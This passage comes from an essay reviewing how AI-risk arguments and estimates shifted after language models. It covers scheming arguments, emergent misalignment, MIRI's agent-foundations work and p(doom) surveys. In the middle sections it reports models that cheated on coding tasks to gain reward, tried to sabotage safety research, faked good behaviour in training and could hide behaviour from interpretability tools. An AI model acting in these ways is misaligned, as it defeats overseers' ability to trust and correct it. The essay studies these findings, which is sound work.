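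The best response to Turner's argument is that even if his account of training is right, the calculations that reward strengthens could amount to a goal, and that goal could be a bad one. Some AI systems also plan explicitly for predicted reward, as a chess program does when it searches for moves with a high estimated chance of winning. And large language models are trained on a lot of text about reinforcement learning, so they contain information about what reward is, which the maze network did not. Turner's argument therefore removed one reason to expect a particular goal, but it didn't show that training produces no goals.

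### Counting possible minds

Another argument for expecting bad goals relies on counting the goals that would make an AI behave well in training. Few goals would make it do so for the right reasons, while almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to scheme, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. If training could produce any of these goals, it seems more likely to produce one that leads to scheming. Yudkowsky's point that human values take a great many bits to describe is similar. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the counting argument at length in 2023 and put the chance of scheming at about 25%.

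Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't work. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs could label ten new pictures in 1,024 ways, only one of which is right. All of them are compatible with perfect scores in training. Counting would give the network about a 0.1% chance of getting all ten right, but real networks often do. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting provides no evidence about scheming either. They also doubted that a network has a separate part that training must fill with one of many possible goals.

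Hubinger answered that they should have counted the possible settings of the numbers inside a network, which training chooses. Many different settings produce the same behaviour, and simple patterns correspond to far more settings than complicated ones do, so this count correctly predicts that the network will recognise the new cats. The same count might still favour scheming, if a schemer's goal is simpler than a faithful copy of what its developers want.

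The cats-and-dogs example does not refute Hubinger's version of the argument, but nobody knows how to do the count for a real model. Belrose and Pope were therefore right that the simple version deserves little weight, and people who had relied on it should have become less confident.

### Whether ability brings wanting

In November 2023, Soares gave a different explanation for why language models seemed to want so little. He argued that their lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. Long projects keep running into unexpected obstacles, so an AI that finishes them must keep finding new ways to reach its target. This is all that Soares meant by "wanting". He made no claim about feelings, and he didn't claim that the AI would want what its makers had trained it to want.

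This was a good answer to people reassured by GPT-4's passivity, because it gave a reason to expect passivity from a model that couldn't yet do long tasks. It also made the view easier to test. Agents now finish long software jobs and try again when a program crashes or a test fails, so they want to finish the job in Soares's thin sense of "want".

But an agent's task usually comes from the user, and an agent that persistently does what it was asked isn't the danger he had in mind. His argument needs a further step, from pursuing assigned goals to having unassigned ones that last from one task to the next. An agent can do long tasks without such goals, just as a contractor can work persistently on one client's building and then on another's.

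In a 2023 exchange about when training on human ratings would stop working, one participant predicted that it would fail for opaque systems that were highly agentic and very aware of their own situation. The participant didn't expect these systems to fail like a bad chatbot, by taking requests absurdly literally, because they would be too capable to make that mistake. Developers have since trained much more agentic systems, so there is now some evidence about how such systems acquire bad behaviour.

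### Insecure code and evil characters

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found the most discussed evidence by accident, while studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. When they asked the resulting model to rate itself out of 100, it gave its code's security a 15 and its own alignment a 40. Because of the alignment score, they decided to check whether the model really was misaligned.

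The fine-tuned model's answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazis, and a suggestion of muffins laced with antifreeze for a user who complained about a husband. None of this was in the 6,000 training examples. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

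They then changed the examples to find the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, reports that the effect disappeared when the code was secure or when the user wanted insecure code for teaching. So the effect depended on the assistant quietly harming someone, not just on the code being flawed. The effect was smaller in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, and Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why the behaviour is bad. Other researchers later used bad medical or financial advice instead of code and got malicious answers 40% of the time. One critic complained that the most dramatic figures for the original experiment depended on hand-picked questions, and that an open model, Qwen, gave bad answers only about 5% of the time.

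Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result on a long list would be, with the real results mixed in among other possible ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the remarks about Hitler and the hostility to humans. The survey was small, but it is better evidence than people's memories of what they expected. When someone online called the finding unsurprising, Evans could point to the ratings researchers had given before they knew which results were real. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he said he knew of no theory that had predicted the finding.

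At least one earlier idea came close to predicting this result. The "Waluigi effect", proposed in 2023, is the idea that training a model to play a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out, and Gwern asked whether the result was hard evidence for it. Janus's picture also explains the result fairly well. An assistant that is honest about everything except Python code would be a strange character, with few like it in human writing. A generally malicious assistant fits the same examples and is much more familiar. OpenAI researchers later found patterns inside a model that corresponded to a "misaligned persona", and showed that a little more training could reverse the change.

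People drew opposite conclusions from the work. The computer scientist Maarten Buyl told Quanta Magazine that it was clear evidence of a huge problem that nobody could solve, and that it supported a growing suspicion that all alignment methods are superficial. Yudkowsky called it "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far", in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, and said he would not have predicted the result. He reasoned that if teaching a model to write bad code makes it evil in general, then the model must have tied its good qualities together, including secure coding. People might therefore get more useful work out of AI before it turned on them, which he still expected to happen eventually.

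These readings are compatible, because a model whose good qualities are linked can also lose them together. Yudkowsky became slightly more hopeful within days of seeing a result he hadn't expected, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he treats every result as bad news.

The misbehaviour also looked unlike scheming because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the models were obviously evil and weren't trying to fool anybody. The later experiments are more worrying. Anthropic researchers trained a Claude model with something close to the company's normal reinforcement learning for coding, but included some tasks on which it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and then began misbehaving in ways unrelated to the tasks. When the researchers let it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward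 as possible. Turner had argued that people shouldn't take for granted that models would have this goal.

Evans told 80,000 Hours that some of Anthropic's internal models had developed some malicious tendencies outside any planned experiment. Anthropic uses these models to measure what they can do, so they answer every request, however harmful. The company had wanted them only to be obedient. Studies have also found models behaving deceptively during training to protect values they already had.

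### Schemers or hot messes

If models do fail, they might fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common. They gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, the same problems at least 30 times each and split the errors into two parts:

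error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has bias but no variance. The researchers defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error.

Models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This held even within a single question, where a model's longer attempts were about as accurate as its shorter ones but their errors were more scattered. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger versions of Qwen3 were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

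Hägele and colleagues wrote in a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that as tasks get harder, incoherence increasingly dominates failures, rather than systematic misalignment. They expected future failures to look more like industrial accidents. For example, an AI running a nuclear power plant might get distracted by French poetry and let the reactor melt down.

A LessWrong contributor, RobertM, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with whether an AI pursues goals. The arithmetic supports him. If a model passes a software test with probability p, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. So a model that passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, and a model that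 almost never passes has an incoherence near 0. A superintelligence that failed at random once in a million attempts would have an incoherence close to the maximum of 1.

RobertM also pointed out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3, for example, incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of the five groups of questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that a hypothesis with nothing to do with the models could explain the same results. Someone replying from the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" was confusing and that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The finding about long reasoning is more solid, because the comparison within questions rules out a simple difference in accuracy as the explanation.

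Some of RobertM's readers thought LessWrong was itself confused about coherence. One cited Google, which is surely less unified than when it had ten employees, but far more powerful. An AI could likewise be a mess of competing habits and still be dangerous. Another reader doubted that AIs would remain incoherent, since AI companies are working hard to make their models stay on track for longer.

### Alignment by default

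In January 2026 a LessWrong contributor complained that long-standing members of the community now thought training on human ratings would probably align AI by default, and couldn't see why. The contributor said everyone had known three years earlier that the method would seem to work for a while. In the contributor's view, the danger had always been that a later model would fake good behaviour, or that small errors in the reward would matter enormously once a model optimised hard enough for it.

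Several people answered with predictions that had failed. In 2022 some researchers had expected models to hide their reasoning in a private code, and this mostly hadn't happened. Some had also said that good values would be much harder for a network to learn than general ability, and so would carry over less well to new situations. But Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, acted as if it cared about people in situations far from anything in its training. The person who made this argument thought the evidence roughly doubled the odds of the more hopeful view, but still considered the overall situation unreasonably dangerous.

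The pessimists also had examples in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023, and a version of GPT-4o that flattered people excessively. One participant asked why the optimists kept citing a model from 2024. Newer models detect more often that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret. None of the evidence covered AIs whose work people can't check.

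The original contributor partly conceded the point and admitted forgetting some of the more pessimistic theories of 2022 because hardly anyone still defended them. A community that quietly drops its failed theories can easily come to believe that it expected everything that happened. But dropping them is also a change of mind, and in this case it didn't require an announcement from anyone famous.

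Others moved back towards pessimism. One commenter on a related post had become more pessimistic over the previous year because he now expected general AI to take longer. He thought this would give developers time to replace language models with designs that don't reason in readable text, and that much of the good news might not apply to those designs. Hubinger took a position in between, writing in late 2025 that most current models were pretty well aligned but that the hard parts of the problem were still to come.

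Later research at Anthropic gives reasons for both optimism and worry. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the test tempted the models themselves rather than asking them for advice. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved but it did no better on separate audits.

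Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) was less encouraging about alignment training. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen the same thing when they trained directly on the test cases. Their more hopeful result came from teaching the reasons for good behaviour, but they had shown it only on older models.

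## Did views change on the worth of abstract theory about agents?

MIRI's main research in the 2010s was agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and agency. This work could be done before there were capable general models to experiment on. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in the summer of 2024. Language models were part of the reason, but MIRI's doubts about its own research began earlier. Some researchers still think the theory is needed.

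### What the theory is about

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explained its subject with two imaginary characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees and acts on the game only through a screen and a controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. The world is bigger than she is, so she can't store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she has to think about herself as an object she could alter or replace. Most standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, but a real AI would be in Emmy's position.

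One of Emmy's problems is delegation. Suppose an AI will build a smarter successor only if it can prove that the successor will be safe. It can't predict everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. So it has to trust the successor on general grounds. If the successor acts only after proving that an action is safe, the first AI just needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true.

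This is much harder than it sounds. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If □P means "the system can prove P", the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. Now let P be "1 = 2". A system that trusted all its own proofs could prove that if it proved 1 = 2, then 1 would equal 2. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 1 = 2, which would make its proofs worthless. The same happens if the AI fully trusts a successor that uses the same system or one that can prove everything the AI can and more.

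An AI can trust a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own. This allows a chain of AIs in which each can prove the next one's system consistent. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and the goal was to build something smarter. *A Simple Model of the Loebstacle* looks for a way around this in which all the AIs use the same system.

Neural networks don't decide what to do by searching for proofs, so this work may seem irrelevant to them. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), anticipated this objection. It argued that similar obstacles appear in early attempts to combine logic with probability, and that people already rely on formal proof when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. Still, people often trust smarter colleagues without proving anything, so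 some weaker kind of trust must work reasonably well.

Löb's theorem can make an AI choose $5 over $10. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an AI takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays better, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the AI takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If the AI proved P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true because the AI would get $5. The second half would be true because the AI wouldn't take the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. The AI can work this out, so it can prove that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, and given enough time to search, it takes the $5. The example shows how hard it is to define what an AI that knows its own program means by "what if I did something else?", although nobody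 would deliberately build this AI.

### Why MIRI wanted theory first

Soares and Fallenstein compared their task to the early history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves don't follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the full tree of possible moves. The tree is far too big to search, but programmers can use Shannon's description to understand what their shortcuts are supposed to approximate. MIRI wanted an equally clear description of good reasoning for an agent like Emmy.

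They admitted that engineers have often built things first and explained them later, but they thought this was too dangerous for superintelligence, because a system can do well in tests and then do something its makers never imagined. Their example was a search program that was supposed to design an oscillator but instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

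In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) called the aim of this work "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a student today can learn to reason correctly about infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700. He didn't expect anyone to learn how to build a safe AI from the theorems themselves.

Soares also wrote that people could build general AI without this understanding. Evolution had produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, and he thought researchers might build general AI in a similar way, by training systems until something worked. He worried that they would then have no idea how to give the system the right goals. So MIRI's case for theory, at least by 2018, did not depend on general AI being impossible without it.

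### The case for prosaic alignment

Christiano made the main case for a different approach in a 2016 essay. He argued that people might build "prosaic AGI", meaning general AI that involves no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. According to *What just happened?*, he was arguing against two groups. One thought nobody could do useful safety work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Christiano replied that if it might look like existing machine learning, researchers already had something to work on. The other, which included people at MIRI, thought prosaic AGI would probably be impossible to align, but Christiano thought it was too early to give up on aligning it.

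His best-known proposal was iterated amplification. Researchers would start with an AI that safely imitates a person answering questions. A person could then break a hard question into parts, give each part to a copy of this AI, and combine the answers. Researchers would train a new AI to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process. Yudkowsky objected that assistants that are safe individually might not be safe as a group, so the proposal obscures the hard part of the problem, which is how the copies interact.

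Language models have supported Christiano's view of how people would build AI. Ngo thinks companies have come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Training on human ratings, which Christiano helped develop, also made models far more useful. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger.

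The record on alignment is weaker. Christiano and others saw training on human ratings as a first step towards supervising AIs whose work people can't check. Ngo says the next step mostly didn't happen, and that Anthropic instead had other AIs do more and more of the checking.

Language models are strong evidence that existing methods will be enough to build general AI, but much weaker evidence that abstract theory can't help to align it. A theory can apply to machines that nobody used it to design, so the first claim doesn't imply the second, though people often treat it as if it did. Engineers had been building steam engines for over a century when Sadi Carnot worked out, in 1824, what limits their efficiency, and his theory applied to the engines they had already built.

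Ngo thinks Christiano and MIRI both overlooked this possibility and treated a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build a different, safer kind of AI from scratch. But developers influence a network's goals while training it, so they could use a theory of goals to decide how to train an otherwise ordinary network. The name "prosaic AI alignment" also obscured this use, because it sounds like alignment by prosaic methods, while Christiano seems to have meant the alignment of prosaic AI.

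Neural networks do make this kind of theory harder to apply, though. A description of perfect reasoning is useful only if real systems resemble it closely enough for its conclusions to apply to them, and a large network is very hard to relate to a short list of axioms. Open Philanthropy's lead on technical safety research raised this problem in 2017, three years before GPT-3. The foundation knew of no case where such a description had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and its lead gave this part of MIRI's research about a 10% chance of being very helpful.

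### How MIRI explained its changes of course

In 2017 MIRI started a second research programme alongside agent foundations. MIRI wanted a new basis for AI that would be transparent from the beginning, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. Researchers wrote software to test their ideas and kept most of the results secret, partly because they might help others build more powerful AI.

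Soares gave several reasons for this in 2018. His colleagues had promising new ideas and more money, and many of them were "somewhat alarmed" by the speed of machine learning. He didn't mention language models, but he wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of general AI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. Ngo now hopes theory can do something similar.

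Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky had lost hope in it partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon general AI might arrive and how hard alignment looked. He couldn't tell whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. He didn't mention GPT-3, which had come out about six months earlier.

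MIRI kept working on agent foundations in 2020. That year Garrabrant published a new way of describing the boundary between an agent and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy worked on how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider. MIRI also employed Hubinger, who compared 11 prosaic alignment proposals. But MIRI's leaders said that their own failure had not made them less pessimistic about other people's approaches.

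*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by Malo Bourgon, the institute's new chief executive, finally included language models among the reasons. Some people at MIRI had been more impressed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they expected, and now thought it more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

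The public reaction to ChatGPT also influenced MIRI. Politicians took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, which made an international agreement to halt AI development seem less hopeless. MIRI therefore put policy and communication ahead of research. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that MIRI wanted a halt long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward". A dissenting note in Bourgon's post argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength, and that MIRI should use its experience with theory to help regulators.

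That June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave. AI was improving so fast that Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic about getting significant results from this kind of work in time.

MIRI had not decided that alignment was possible without a much deeper understanding of AI. People who think that such understanding is necessary, and that nobody will have it in time, have a good reason to campaign for more time. But a reader of MIRI's newsletter asked why MIRI would stop supporting this research when the benefit of a pause is that it gives people time to do something. Soares and Yudkowsky want to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people this would produce. The reader pointed out that those people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible.

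### Who still defends theory

Abram Demski lost his job when the team left, but he kept working on the same problem, which he summed up in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* as "when can one intelligence trust another?" Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him he should continue roughly what he had been doing.

Other researchers are also still working on abstract theory about agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself, and proposed two that avoid the problem. In a neighbouring field, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that a program should be allowed to modify itself only if each change comes with a proof. She thinks progress in language models and software verification makes this worth another look. Her proposal resembles Yudkowsky's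 old hope for an AI that verifies changes to its own code, although a proof about code may reveal very little about a neural network's goals.

John Wentworth works on a theory that applies more directly to neural networks. He studies why different minds might arrive at the same concepts. A tree has many details, but only a few, such as its height and position, help predict what happens far away from it. If that is why people think in terms of trees, a network trained on data from the same world should learn a similar concept, and researchers might be able to find it inside the network. Wentworth's work could therefore help researchers get an AI to pursue something people care about.

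The field also still has meetings and some public funding. Carnegie Mellon University hosted an agent foundations conference in 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute funds alignment research that draws on complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. Much of this work is theory about supervising AI rather than about ideal agents. For example, Geoffrey Irving, who joined the institute after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, uses complexity theory to study debate, in which AIs argue with each other to help a person judge a question that would otherwise be too hard. Ngo considers debate the only approach of this kind with substantive theoretical results, though he hasn't evaluated them closely and none has yet struck him as a significant insight.

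Ngo is now excited about agent foundations because he expects companies to build general AI out of neural networks without understanding it. His position is coherent, but so far it is mostly a hope, since no leading company is known to train its models with a technique from agent foundations.

### Why the work declined

Language models refuted very little of the theory itself. Löb's theorem is still true, and an AI that builds other AIs still needs some basis for trusting them. But language models gave safety researchers something else to study. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a collection of 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024, Hubinger defended MIRI's earlier research, saying that there had been no capable general models to experiment on at the time. He said that the best work was now all empirical, and that experiments had looked much less promising three or four years before.

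Others in the interviews were harsher. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that past theory-only projects had not worked very well, and he expected the same of current ones, including Wentworth's. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the interviews don't include its views.

Slow progress explains MIRI's decision in 2020 better than language models do, since Soares gave slow progress as a reason and didn't mention language models. Even *Deconfusion*, a sympathetic wiki page, says that the work "hasn't succeeded yet". The way MIRI ran its research may be partly to blame. Demski thinks secrecy slowed the research significantly by cutting researchers off from feedback, though some of his former colleagues disagree.

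By 2024, MIRI's main reason for moving away from abstract theory about agents was lack of time. Ten years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein had written that solutions to their problems would help whether smarter-than-human AI arrived in ten years or a hundred. MIRI had given up on finding the solutions in time but had not decided they would be useless, so that claim could still be true. Short timelines can't be the whole explanation, though, because nine years would have been plenty if the researchers had been close to solving their main problems.

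Money doesn't explain MIRI's choices very well. By the time it announced that its newer programme had failed, it had received more than $6 million in 2020, and it felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. Money probably mattered more for researchers elsewhere. In the comments on Ngo's essay, a member of the research group ACS recalled that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group chose not to publish these ideas and went on studying agents made up of other agents. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Another participant said he could very likely earn ten times as much by taking a job that advanced AI's abilities. With incentives like these, theory would have lost people even if it had been going well, so the departures are only weak evidence of whether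 it was worth doing.

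## Did estimates of the risk of catastrophe change?

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It depends on most of the beliefs covered so far, such as when general AI will arrive and whether it will pursue goals of its own. Those beliefs changed a good deal after GPT-3, so p(doom) might have changed too. In two surveys of people who work on these risks, the median answer was 30% in 2021 and 25% in 2026. The surveys had different questions and respondents, so the similar medians are very weak evidence that p(doom) stayed about the same.

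### What the surveys measured

Researchers have collected such estimates since at least 2008, when attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks put the chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 5%. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) sent a survey to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out. Among the 75 who replied, the median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%. An existential catastrophe meant the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent loss of most of its potential, whether because the AI itself went wrong or because people used it badly.

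Nine months later, in May 2021, MIRI's Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and similar places, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%. He also asked how likely the same loss was as a result of too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. Individual answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

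The risk surely didn't triple in nine months. If anything, Clarke's survey should have produced the higher number, because its question also covered misuse. Part of the difference came from who answered. Among people who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey, and the MIRI staff gave a median of 70%. But the median was still 26% among people who named another employer, so MIRI staff don't explain the whole difference. Clarke and colleagues had offered a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger asked for a number. His wording may also have raised the answers, because it counted any future drastically worse than the best possible one, which could include a wonderful future.

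These two surveys differ by 20 percentage points, four times the difference between the 2021 and 2026 estimates, so a real change of a few points would be impossible to detect.

Bensinger's survey contains one weak sign of an earlier change. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent, drastic loss from an unsolved technical safety problem above 10%. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did. He thought the field had probably shifted since 2017, but also suspected his prediction had been wrong from the start.

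AI researchers as a whole give lower estimates in surveys. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey, which thousands of people answered, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar was 5% or 10%, depending on which of three versions of the question respondents saw. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship, but the gap is so wide that a survey's result will depend heavily on how many safety researchers it includes.

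| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Conference attendees | Superintelligent AI causes extinction by 2100 | 5% |
| August 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
| May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Future drastically worse because AI didn't do what its deployers intended | 30% |
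| Autumn 2023 | Thousands of AI researchers | Extinction or similar, in three wordings | 5% or 10% |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

### The dispute over the 2026 summit

The last survey in the table comes from the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for a small group of leaders in the field. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave risk estimates from 5% to 95%, and nine of them gave 70% or more. Their median date for AGI, which the survey defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033.

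The question didn't mention AI, and one attendee thought most of the risk came from disasters such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, and attendees disagreed about what disempowerment meant and whether it would be bad. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power, perhaps in a future that was still worth having.

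The choice of outcome can affect a risk estimate more than any change of mind. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, commented under the results that he gave AI a 35% chance of taking over within ten years. He mostly agreed with his colleague Greenblatt about what would follow, and Greenblatt thought a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. That implies about a 9% chance of extinction, so Shlegeris could report a p(doom) of 35% or 9%, depending on whether he meant takeover or extinction.

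Jan Kulveit, who works on the risks of many AIs interacting, objected to how the organisers had presented the results. He said they had chosen guests partly for holding a certain cluster of views, given them memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, polled them, and then announced what "leaders and key thinkers" believed. He estimated that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. He singled out the memos arguing for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. In the survey, 43 of the 59 attendees wanted more resources for that work, while on average they slightly favoured devoting fewer resources to preventing AI itself from taking over.

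The organiser who replied accepted that the event selected for people worried about existential risk, and that some had answered the survey after seeing the agenda and the memos. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start. They soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some of their picks ranked below others. The organiser had also heard people disagree about priorities before the event, which was partly why the survey existed. The organiser thought many attendees had probably answered before reading much, but admitted to not having full data on this.

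Another commenter listed several groups that the summit might have missed, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. The commenter thought the organisers should check whether they had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus. An attendee estimated that about half of these groups were decently represented.

Kulveit's point about the memos applies mainly to the answers about priorities. Comparing early and late replies might have settled whether the memos influenced those answers. The memos probably had less influence on the 25% risk estimate, since many attendees had been thinking about the risk for years. Selection bias is a bigger problem for that estimate, because people who think the risk is tiny, or that AGI is a century away, rarely become leaders in AI safety.

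### What the 2026 polls found

Polls open to anyone on the Effective Altruism Forum reached a wider group that summer. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked forum users in June how strongly they agreed with various statements, and *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) followed in July with another set of polls. The polls didn't ask for p(doom), but several statements concerned beliefs that it depends on.

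In the July set, 84% of voters agreed that deceptive AIs could hide unwanted behaviour from the tools researchers use to study a model's internal calculations. A separate panel of 14 researchers was almost evenly split. One panellist thought hiding would be a problem only if developers put strong pressure on the model during training or let it train its successor, while another expected a long contest between the AIs and the tools.

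In their June comments, the voters disagreed widely about alignment. Michael Dickens didn't expect any current approach to work. Peter McCluskey thought that research on AIs that let people correct them had produced a decent outline of how to keep a partly aligned AI's values stable. Max Clarke denied that an AI could be partly aligned in any meaningful sense.

The panel's answers are weak evidence of what alignment researchers as a whole believe. CaML, which ran the polls, works on giving AI compassion for all sentient beings. A reader, Howie Lempel, counted about five panellists who mainly studied animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI, and at least two others with an unusual focus on suffering. The panel and the voters differed most on whether preventing vast amounts of suffering was a better use of extra effort than preventing existential catastrophes. The panel leaned towards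 agreeing and the voters towards disagreeing, as one would expect from how CaML chose the panel.

Vasco Grilo, another forum user, complained to Brazilek and colleagues that his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on how he read the terms. Woodward acknowledged the problem but said that more precise questions might put people off answering.

### Experts and superforecasters argue it out

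In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether hearing each other's arguments would bring people's estimates together. Superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By the end, the median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median AI expert gave a 12% chance.

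The institute tried again in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. This time it recruited 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts whom Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists had suggested. For eight weeks they read, wrote and argued on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Neither group changed its estimates much. At the end, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%.

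The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen later. The sceptics thought that very large changes usually take a long time, and that killing or permanently disempowering everyone would be very hard. When the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%.

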